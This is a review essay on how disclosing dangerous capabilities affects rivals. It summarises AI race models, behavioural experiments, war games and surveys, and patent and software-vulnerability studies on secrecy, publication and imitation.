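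The harm close rivals do depends on decisiveness (m). At m = 1, one of two equal states that reduces its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%, which is hardly worth the danger. At m = 10, the same reduction raises its chance to 73%. If decisiveness falls, close rivals become more careful quickly if they know each other's strength. States with private information adjust more slowly because they expect a typical rival to be further from them in strength, so a small change in safety has less effect on who wins.

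For enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information when m was below 6 and more dangerous when m was above 6. But high decisiveness doesn't always make public information more dangerous. In the 2013 model the better performer always wins, yet public information was still safer in the first row of the table above.

They associate low decisiveness with early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high decisiveness with the final stages or with improvements to an existing technology. On this view, a state is more likely to reduce the danger if it reveals its research capability early than if it waits until just before the finish. But the model assumes that both states know m, whereas real governments would have to estimate it and could disagree. One that thinks the finish is near might cut corners while the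 other sees no reason to hurry.

The losing state can also cause an accident if it tests its own version of the technology. When Emery-Xu and colleagues added this possibility to their model, the danger rose under all three kinds of information. Each state now bears part of the risk from its rival's carelessness and receives only part of the benefit of its own caution.

### Laggards that can wait

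In these models each side chooses a safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead studies states that can wait until they understand a technology better before they deploy it. A laggard with little hope of winning, or with only moderate hostility to the leader, holds back unless it catches up. But a fairly capable laggard that strongly opposes the leader may deploy the technology before it is safe.

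In the last case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. A state slightly behind may have a realistic chance of winning only if it cuts corners, but once it draws level it can compete without doing so. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, a tie can be the most dangerous position. The results differ partly because Stafford and colleagues let states learn over time, so a state that cuts corners now gives up the chance to deploy a safer version later.

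In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state has reason to be cautious about revealing its lead if its rival would discover that it is almost level, and in the model with waiting, if a hostile rival would discover that it is behind but still close enough to gamble. A leader would need to know a good deal about its rival to tell which danger is greater.

### Learning that a rival has stopped

Developers can also disclose that they have stopped. In January 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms with this attitude would stop.

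In the model, both firms advance at the same steady speed until they stop permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. At each moment, development carries some risk (the hazard rate) of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. This risk disappears only after both have stopped.

They first assumed that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that both know they are rational. There is then a ceiling, a level of technology that neither firm will pass. When an equally advanced rival stops, a firm keeps going if a little more progress would raise its profits at a greater percentage rate than the hazard. The ceiling is the first level at which this is no longer true. A firm that reaches it can safely stop, because its rival will see this and prefer to stop as well.

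There is also a floor, which is the level at which a monopolist would stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the floor is 1.9 units of technology and the ceiling is 3.5, and the hazard almost doubles between them. Perfect information prevents an endless race in this example, but competition can still take the firms well past the floor.

In the next version of the model, a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The firm that stops first loses ground during the delay and remains exposed to disaster from its rival's work. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its plan alone, though equilibria in which they stop still exist. If detection is fast enough, and under some further conditions on profits and risk, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They may still go past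 the ceiling because each would rather stop second, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion as the average delay shrinks.

In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, even very slow detection of a stop is enough to keep racing forever from being an equilibrium, as long as each firm is certain that the other is rational. If the firms keep racing, disaster strikes after one unit of time on average. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average detection delay is at least 15 units.

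### Trust and faster detection

A firm may not be certain that its rival is rational, so Fudenberg and Koh added a chance, small or large, that the rival is irrational and will never stop. They found three zones of trust, where trust is the probability that a rival is rational.

- When trust is low, rational firms never stop in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- At medium trust there are two kinds of equilibrium. Rational firms may stop immediately at the same time, or they may race forever.
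- When trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely to hold out. The probability that two rational firms race forever then has an upper limit, which falls with the square of the odds.

Faster detection moves the boundaries between these zones in opposite directions. It helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival notices sooner and follows, but it also helps a firm that wants to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If both firms prefer to wait for proof, their plan to stop together fails.

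The table shows Fudenberg and Koh's example with odds of 0.09 (a chance of about 8%) that the rival is rational. Each figure is a rational firm's expected payoff relative to its current profits. The first two payoffs apply if a rational rival stops now, and the third applies if it stops only after noticing that the first firm has stopped.

| Average delay in noticing a stop | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Both race forever |
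|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 3.3, stopping together is better than waiting for proof, so an early stop can hold. Once the delay falls below about 2.3, waiting is better and the joint stop no longer holds. At a delay of 1.0, stopping first is still worse than racing, so both firms race. Below about 0.56, for example at 0.5, stopping first is better than racing, and an early stop is possible again, with one firm stopping first and the other following.

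The recovery is only partial. At a delay of 0.5, the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still about 90%, and even instant detection lowers it only to about 30%. With these figures, faster detection prevents an early stop and then makes it possible again only when the chance of a rational rival is between roughly 7% and 12%. At such low levels of trust, disaster is almost certain anyway, since a single irrational firm is enough to cause it. Faster detection can therefore backfire, but the example gives little reason to expect this between firms that trust each other more.

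### Progress that rivals cannot see

A developer may have a much stronger AI model internally than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied this problem with firms that can slow down, pause and restart. In their game, safety research advances at a constant rate and there is danger only while the most advanced deployed technology is ahead of it, so firms can avoid the danger by keeping pace with safety research.

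If a firm's internal progress stays hidden until deployment, it can secretly speed up while its rival keeps to the safe pace. Suppose the delay between internal progress and deployment is L, a racing firm advances at speed 1, and safety advances at speed g. By the time the rival notices, the racing firm has a lead of L(1 − g). With g = 0.5 and a delay of one year, the lead equals six months of racing. The rival can then race too, but it cannot remove that lead.

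How quickly the firms see each other's progress matters only at intermediate levels of risk, where they can keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough. When the risk of disaster is low, they race whatever the delay, and when it is high enough, they can keep to the safe pace whatever the delay. With profit figures from one of the examples in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safety threshold, the longest delay that still allows restraint is about 0.6 units of time. A racing firm could more than triple its profits in that time if its rival made no progress.

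This gives firms a reason to commit to disclosing internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could make such a commitment possible, and give the AI evaluation organisation METR as an example. The evaluator would have to report progress regularly, because if a company announced progress only when it suited the company, rivals could not tell whether silence meant restraint or hidden progress.

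### If disclosure is false, costly or useful to the rival

The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu assume either that the sides know each other's research capability or that they don't. No side can choose whether to reveal its capability or lie about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested adding voluntary disclosure and spying in future work.

A leader would often gain from exaggerating its lead. In the first example, with enmity of 0.5 and a true lead of 0.1, the laggard chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the leader 0.2. If the laggard believed the lead was 0.3, it would choose 0.3. The leader could then win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would double its chance of success and cut the chance of disaster from 80% to about 60%. But the laggard has good reason to doubt such a claim, as states do when they bargain before a war. Exaggeration can also frighten a rival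 into racing harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this in the American response to Soviet boasts about missiles in the late 1950s.

The models also assume that developers lose nothing by disclosing their capabilities. If developers lose as much by proving their strength as the owner of a secret weapon can, they may stay silent even when public information would make the race safer for everyone.

The assumption that disclosure doesn't help the rival build the technology may matter most. With enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can maintain full safety. Suppose its announcement shows the laggard which approach works, and the laggard narrows the gap by 0.3. The lead falls to 0.2, the leader reduces its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60%. In this case, the leader would have done better to prove the size of its lead without revealing its approach, if it could.

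Under other conditions, helping a rival can reduce the danger. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled pacts in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular kind of technology. They found that when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considered an extreme case in which every AI laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. No laboratory can get ahead by working faster, and each bears the full risk created by its own research, because its discoveries advance all the others. The laboratories therefore slow to the pace they would choose together. In an illustrative scenario with three laboratories, slowing to that pace lengthens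 the most dangerous period of AI development from 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

These figures follow from assumptions about the risk and the reward for winning, so they are not forecasts. Gan also notes that real laboratories publish late, keep some research private and cannot prevent foreign rivals from reading what they release. A rival that reads everything and publishes nothing can still get ahead. One company's disclosure therefore does not have the same effect as a rule that binds every company.

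Finally, all these models assume that the sides already know how dangerous the technology is, whereas a warning about a dangerous capability may be useful mainly because they do not. In the main model of *Racing to Ruin*, a higher hazard lowers both the floor and the ceiling, so convincing two firms that the risk is greater than they thought should make them stop earlier.

This result depends on the danger ending when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh also considered a technology that remains dangerous after development stops. In that case, a firm stops developing it when the percentage gain in profits from further progress is no greater than λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast the hazard rises with further progress, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. Suppose λ′ is 0.02 and r is 0.05. If λ is 0.05, the firm stops once the gain falls to 20%. If a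 warning convinces it that λ is really 0.15, with λ′ unchanged, it continues until the gain falls to 10%. The firm then expects to lose its future profits soon in any case, so it has less reason to protect them by stopping.

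## Experiments, war games and surveys

In the race models, each side decides how much safety to give up. Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of online volunteers play a simple technology race to see how people make a similar choice. Others have used surveys and war games to study how people react to news of a rival's weapons. None of these studies directly tests advance disclosure between governments, but some come close.

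### Racing against a visible rival

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which two players each ran a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know in advance which round would be the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize.

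Each round of unsafe development raised a player's chance of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. The researchers set the chance at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs if a player chose unsafe development in every round.

The rules made caution hard to sustain. In a nine-round race with the 90% maximum, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each. If one of them made a single unsafe move, that player would take the whole prize and finish with about 110 units, but would run a 10% risk of losing them.

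Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions, that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk, measured beforehand, would predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players made unsafe choices about equally often at both levels of risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In one of the main regressions, for players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round (a log-odds increase of 0.64). If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development after a safe move by the rival, the chance would rise to about 65% after an unsafe move.

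The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to turn to unsafe development. This result was barely significant when the researchers took each player's first move into account (p = 0.048) and not significant when they didn't (p = 0.113). The same regressions imply that players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival were, if anything, slightly less likely to play unsafe when behind. The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to take risks, because a player who stayed behind could not suffer a setback.

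The researchers found these patterns after their own predictions had failed, so confirming them would require repeating the experiment. The researchers also caution that the patterns are associations. A player's move depends on the whole history of the race, so the figures don't isolate the effect of one unsafe move on the next.

The study bears on disclosure only indirectly, because every player always saw the rival's last move, accumulated risk and position. No group raced without this information, so the results cannot show whether seeing a rival makes people more or less careful. The race models differ on this. A disclosed capability is also more like a rival's position than a rival's last move, and the results on position are less reliable.

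Players were more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had played safe. Proof that a competitor is being careful might therefore make others more cautious, while news that it is neglecting safety might make them less so. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency as one way to reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour, and list it among the measures that future experiments should test.

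### What voters want when a rival arms

Governments need voters' consent to pay for weapons, even though voters don't decide whether to build them. In *Attention beyond the battlefield*, Kostyuk and Shandler (2026) used a survey experiment to study how news of foreign military developments affects how much Americans want their government to spend on defence. The developments occurred outside any crisis and involved general military strength, cyber capabilities or nuclear capabilities. Voters paid particular attention to foreign cyber build-ups. Some respondents assessed the news rationally, and others relied on mental shortcuts.

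This is a little surprising, since voters can picture a missile more easily than anything a cyber build-up produces. The finding suggests that news of a rival's AI hacking tools might also get the public's attention. However, respondents give up nothing by telling a survey they want more military spending, and their answers don't show whether the money would go to defences or to similar weapons.

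In a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 39% of Americans supported and 48% opposed US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries. When asked about a case where other nations developed such weapons first, 53% supported US development and 32% opposed it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that Gallup surveyed 3,128 US adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025, and that strong support rose by 13 percentage points, to 25%.

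The 14-point rise in support is large for changing one condition in a question. It suggests that many people who dislike these weapons dislike falling behind even more, and it fits the worry that disclosure leads to imitation. But Vigers and Lall do not say that separate, randomly assigned groups answered the two questions. If the same people answered both, some may have changed their answer because they inferred from the second question that the new condition ought to matter.

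The situation was also hypothetical, and respondents did not have to decide whether to believe a foreign government's claim or an intelligence report. Because they could only support or oppose building the weapons, their answers don't show how many would have preferred a treaty.

Warnings about AI may not make people more reluctant to give it to the military. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. It asked about six military uses of AI, from decision support to fully autonomous lethal force, which was the least popular use in every country. People who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had predicted they would be less supportive.

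Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may see a dangerous technology as something their country needs. If so, a developer that publicises a dangerous capability to encourage restraint could increase demand for it instead. The survey cannot establish this, because the researchers did not vary how risky AI appeared to respondents. People who follow the news closely, for example, might both worry more about AI and be more willing to accept its military use. Perceived benefits were in any case the best predictor of support, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy.

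### A secret weapon in a nuclear crisis

In a war game, players act as the government that has to respond. Most games are run only once, so it is hard to tell what caused the result. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023) ran the same game with 115 teams and 580 players, at sites including universities, military colleges and a national laboratory. They changed only what the teams knew about a cyber weapon.

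Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and announced that it had taken over the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and readied its nuclear forces. The teams wrote a response plan for each crisis, and the players then explained their choices in individual surveys.

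The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four conditions. Some teams read that they had a secret cyber exploit that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Others read an intelligence report saying that the neighbour had such an exploit against them and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. A third group received both pieces of news, and a fourth learned that neither side had an exploit.

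| What the team knew | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Only we have an exploit | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides have one | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour has one | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side has one | 28% | 0% |

The teams that learned only of the neighbour's exploit most resemble a government that has just learned of a rival's dangerous capability. None of them struck first, though many strategists would expect such a government to do so for fear of losing its nuclear weapons. They were no more likely than the teams without any exploit to raise the alert in the first crisis, and they were the least likely of all to do so in the second. In the first crisis, about 60% of players on these teams thought the weakness had made their team more restrained about using nuclear weapons, and one player doubted whether "our nuclear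 deterrence was real".

More worryingly, several teams responded to the news by giving lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons or proposing to automate the launch, so that they could still retaliate. One team with both pieces of news told its commanders to respond with nuclear weapons even to a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order. The order was a countermeasure, and disclosing it was meant to make the exploit too dangerous to use. This plan would also have made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

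Having an exploit was more dangerous than being vulnerable to one. In the second crisis, 82% of teams used their exploit when only they had one, and 92% did when both sides had one. Many combined it with air strikes or special forces raids on the neighbour's nuclear weapons. The briefing described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. About 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second crisis.

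That finding matters for disclosure to a home government because a briefing on what a new AI model can do to foreign computer systems is only partly a warning. Officials also learn from it that their own side may have a powerful weapon, and in this game, players who received that kind of news became bolder.

Each condition had only about 29 teams, and 21% is about six of them, so the exact rates of nuclear use are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. The teams never faced a live opponent, so they could not learn how the neighbour would react to an attack or an announcement.

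The teams also learned of the neighbour's exploit from their own intelligence service, and the neighbour lost nothing as a result. The game therefore leaves out the two main obstacles to disclosure in bargaining theory, which are that rivals may not believe the disclosure and that the weapon may lose its value once disclosed.

### Crisis exercises about advanced AI

RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Girven counts 52 two-hour sessions, which used nine crisis scenarios and included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. In the scenario described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advise the US president on two pieces of news. First, intelligence agencies report that China's leaders have decided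 to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks the government for support because it has crossed a threshold that it claims is AGI.

In the scenario, a rival's plans are discovered and a developer makes a disclosure to its home government. In six sessions, participants had to judge whether the technical claims behind both were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and they discussed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Here, a company's disclosure could lead the government to help it develop AI faster.

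Given the same news, participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder the Chinese programme, while those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

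All the participants heard both reports, so Predd and colleagues could not compare them with people who had heard only one or neither. The exercise can show which questions officials may ask and which arguments they find persuasive, but not how often a disclosure would lead to a particular decision.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, separate teams play rival governments and can respond to each other. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers also reported that companies in the game often emphasised safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Such behaviour would give a government reason to doubt a reassuring disclosure.

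The first result resembles the preventive attacks described in bargaining theory, but "sometimes" is too vague to show how often it occurred. It is also unclear whether the players concluded that they were behind because of the leader's own disclosures, the rivals' spying or the general course of the game.

One small study randomly assigned some participants to read about a rival's AI breakthrough. In the pilot reported in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from a chat channel for LessWrong readers estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next 100 years. About half first read a scenario in which they were the US president and a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly. In the scenario, China was about to give the system control of its military, and every adviser recommended an immediate strike.

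Those who read the scenario gave higher estimates for all four kinds of cooperation. For example, their average estimate for a mutual pause in AI development was 19%, compared with 13% in the other group. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.040. However, 38% of those who read the scenario (about eight people) authorised the strike.

The strike figure has no comparison group, because only the people who read the scenario had the option of authorising a strike. The scenario also combined news of a breakthrough, Chinese deception and unanimous military advice, any of which could have affected the answers. Even the difference in the estimates is weak evidence about behaviour, because people can expect two countries to cooperate eventually without choosing to cooperate with a rival that has just pulled ahead.

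### Evidence from officials

No published study appears to have randomly assigned serving officials to receive a briefing or demonstration of a dangerous AI capability and compared their decisions with those of officials who received none. A government could run such a study by briefing similar offices in random order and recording what each did before the next was briefed. This would delay the warning to some offices, and those offices might learn of the capability before their briefings.

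The nearest substitute is a survey of national security practitioners. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them between April 30 and July 15, 2026, in the months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Of these, 87% were current or former US government employees, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. Most expected something like AGI by 2032. Among those who answered both relevant questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

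In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that many respondents had needed to update their predictions in the last few months. The year's disclosures could have prompted those updates, but so could ordinary use of new models or press reports of AI incidents. The researchers surveyed people only once and did not assign anyone to receive particular news, so they cannot separate these causes.

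The survey also shows that officials can accept a warning without being able to act on it. Respondents broadly wanted safeguards but had little confidence that institutions were ready to provide them. They saw slow responses, weak legal frameworks and poor coordination as bigger gaps in defence than technical problems. They also agreed that the government lacked a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems, which officials would need to check a company's claims.

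### Why leaders may respond differently

Volunteers in a race game risk only a small payment, far less than a president who might start a war by misjudging a rival. Higher stakes could make leaders more cautious than players, or more willing to take drastic action against a threat they believe is real. The teams in the nuclear game mostly avoided using nuclear weapons, but fear could have either strengthened or weakened that restraint in a real invasion.

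Players also receive unusually clear information. They usually accept the briefing as true, because the game makes little sense otherwise. Lewis feared that news might become distorted on its way up a hierarchy, but this cannot happen when everyone on the team reads the same briefing.

Groups and institutions can restrain individuals too. One player in the nuclear game reported being "overruled and impeached" after pushing for a nuclear attack. Real leaders can choose and dismiss their advisers, but they also have to deal with legislatures, allies and courts. A two-hour exercise leaves little room for these pressures. It also ends before players face the consequences of their decisions, whereas a government that reacts badly to one disclosure may receive fewer in future.

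Students and members of the public may know little about the weapons in a scenario, so the wording of the briefing can strongly affect their responses. Former officials know how governments work and can speak more freely than those still in office. But they no longer see current intelligence, and those who agree to join an AI exercise may take the subject more seriously than their former colleagues do. Most of the players and respondents were also from the United States or friendly countries, and an American playing a Chinese official can only guess how Chinese leaders would react to an American disclosure.

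Random assignment reduces some of these problems. If volunteers are more peaceful than leaders in every condition, the rate of nuclear use in a game will be too low, but the difference between the conditions may still be about right. That difference will be wrong if leaders and volunteers respond differently to the news itself. A defence minister who has seen secret weapons fail might trust a new cyber exploit less than the players did, and having one would then affect the minister's decisions less than it affected theirs.

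## Statistical studies of secrecy, publication and imitation

Wars and new laws have sometimes changed what thousands of inventors could keep secret. Economists have used these changes as natural experiments to measure how much others build on an invention once they can read about it. Other researchers have compared software flaws that became public in different ways, or studied states with secret allies.

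Much of the evidence on imitation comes from patents, which give inventors a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how their inventions work. Newer patents cite older ones on closely related inventions, so economists count citations to estimate how much work followed an invention. Patent examiners added most of the citations in older American patents, so a citation shows that two inventions are closely related, but not that the second inventor had read about the first.

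### Secrecy orders

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the effects of this policy. By 1945 the office had issued more than 11,000 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications, on inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors under an order who disclosed their inventions risked up to two years in prison. On November 30, 1945 the office lifted almost all the orders at once.

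Gross measured the gap between secret and open patents in each filing year and checked how it changed as the period of secrecy grew shorter. The secrecy orders ended together, so an order held up a 1940 application by about two and a half years and a 1945 application hardly at all. A simple comparison of secret and open patents would have been misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy. The secret patents eventually received over 1.5 times as many citations as others from the same field and year.

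For firms outside the government's war research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely ever to be cited than those filed in 1940, relative to open patents of the same age. Most of the difference came from citations by inventions filed three or four years later, and it then faded. Gross concluded that secrecy had prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but that the ideas were not permanently forgotten. He found no such effect for the government's contractors, who could get permission to share secret work with military suppliers.

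Gross also checked whether the orders kept ideas out of print. He tracked 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. Until 1945, use of the stems from secret patents did not grow relative to use of the others, either in the text of open patents or in the books that Google has scanned, but it then jumped.

Gross found little sign that officials had become choosier during the war. If they had, the later secret patents would have been better inventions, which could explain the rise in citations. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no similar pattern. Gross excluded the patents of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, because most of them stayed secret after 1945. This is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in weapons. His word counts also can't show what foreign governments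 learned from spies.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000, when there was no world war to distort the results. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they looked at the older patents that the secret inventions had built on. They matched 1,313 of these with 3,176 similar patents that had led to published inventions and had been equally popular until then. While the secrecy orders were in force, 40% fewer follow-on inventions appeared in the lines of research that had lost an invention to secrecy. The shortfall continued after the orders ended.

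This is a large effect, but about 60% of the expected work still went ahead. Fields that attract secrecy orders may differ from the comparison fields in ways the matching missed. Some follow-on inventions may also have been secret and therefore not counted. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found a similar decline among firms outside the defence industry, which makes it less likely that changes in military contractors' patenting habits explain the result.

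### Publishing applications sooner

A 1999 law had the opposite effect. American patent applications had stayed secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The law required the office to publish most applications filed on or after November 29, 2000, 18 months after filing. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared 316,563 American patents with European patents on the same inventions. The European office already published applications at 18 months, so its patents show what would probably have happened to citations without the new law.

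After the change, the American patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years, and the first few citations arrived 25 to 29% sooner. Companies in the fields with the longest delays before it raised their research spending. The effects on citations were strongest in fields where many applicants gave up foreign protection to keep their applications secret, which suggests that publication helps others most in the fields where inventors most want to avoid it.

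The same inventions were already public in Europe, so the comparison works only if American inventors had not read about them there. Hegde and colleagues cite evidence that inventors mostly draw on work from their own country, and they found a larger effect using Japanese patents, which are harder for Americans to search. If some inventors read the European versions, the true effect of publication is larger than the estimate. But the change also made American applications easier for examiners to search, so part of the increase in citations may reflect better searching. Baruffaldi and Simeth compared patents filed just before and after the deadline in *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, and also found that more information flowed from patents.

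With earlier publication, very similar patents became less alike while loosely related ones became more alike, so the effect was not simply more copying. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. Inventors who learned early that someone had beaten them to an idea apparently moved on to a related one.

### How quickly others match an AI model

The imitation of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, is a well-documented early case in AI. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 history for Rethink Priorities, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. The AI company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Meta explicitly tried to replicate GPT-3 and took 23 months to produce and share an equally good model. Developers had until then mostly obtained such models through their own incremental research, according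 to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*.

DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021. Anyone judging by publications would have thought that it took 19 months to overtake GPT-3.

More recent estimates compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. They measure the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open one matching it. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, having earlier estimated three. Using a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, the best open model it lists, down from a peak of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

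These figures may make imitators look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions or train on them by accident. The two analyses also disagree about the trend. This one finds the smallest gap around January 2025, only weeks after the other finds the widest. Even for a single model, the estimated lag depends on the test. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* judged DeepSeek V3 about equal to GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

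None of these lags measures the effect of disclosure. Suppose a company announces a capability in January and a rival matches it in July. If the rival would have matched it by August anyway, the announcement saved it one month. If the rival had abandoned that line of research and would otherwise have needed three years, the announcement saved it two and a half years. The measured lag is six months in both cases. The estimates also leave out models that companies have built but not released, which could make the true lead longer or shorter.

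### What the imitator learned from

A developer that discloses a capability in advance can control only some of the sources a rival learns from, so it matters which ones the rival used.

The value of knowing only that something is possible is the hardest to measure. A patent shows that an invention exists and explains how to make it, so the patent studies can't separate the two effects. The GPT-3 paper also combined results with methods. The closest thing to a test began in March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 without revealing its size, design or training data. Other companies have also kept many of their methods private, but open-weight developers have still kept matching closed models, recently within ten months on all the measures above. This suggests that hiding methods delays imitators by months rather than years, but it doesn't show that the announcements helped them, because they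 had other sources.

The evidence that disclosure affects what others do is strongest for published methods. The patent studies found that withholding a full technical description, or publishing it sooner, clearly changed what others invented. AI researchers publish many of their methods, and a company that keeps its own work secret can't stop others from publishing similar results.

A rival can also collect thousands of answers from a stronger model and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. This requires access to the model, which an announcement doesn't provide. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, rivals learned what to aim for, but most had no outputs to imitate. Access also benefits the model's owner. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on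 feedback from their users, which outsiders don't have.

Staff who leave take their knowledge with them, whether or not their employer has published it. Several of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and they hardly needed the paper to build a similar model. A thief who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, doesn't need to understand how its developer made it. Silence doesn't prevent hiring or theft, but an announcement may show a rival whom to recruit and what is worth stealing. This is a form of Bostrom's attention hazard.

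### Patches and attacks

Software flaws offer better evidence on defence than patents do, because records show when a flaw became public, when the vendor fixed it and when attacks began. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found that disclosing a flaw made the vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment, after adjusting for other differences between flaws.

However, when Shape of Code (2016) plotted the researchers' raw data for 2001 to 2003, publicly known flaws had gone unpatched for longer than flaws only the vendor knew about. One explanation is that people who find a dangerous flaw tend to report it privately, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. The estimated benefit of disclosure therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers adjusted for severity.

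Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch by comparing the old code with the new. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on secret, published and patched flaws. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, but patching one that had been secret caused a spike that gradually died down. The comparison probably understates attacks on secret flaws, since defenders have trouble recognising an attack on a weakness they don't know about.

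The amount of detail disclosed matters too. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared security flaws whose finders published everything with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more targets. A course summary from Temple University adds that the total number of attacks stayed the same, so full disclosure mainly moved them earlier. This comparison may also be skewed, because finders choose how to disclose, and those who publish everything may be dealing with different kinds of flaws.

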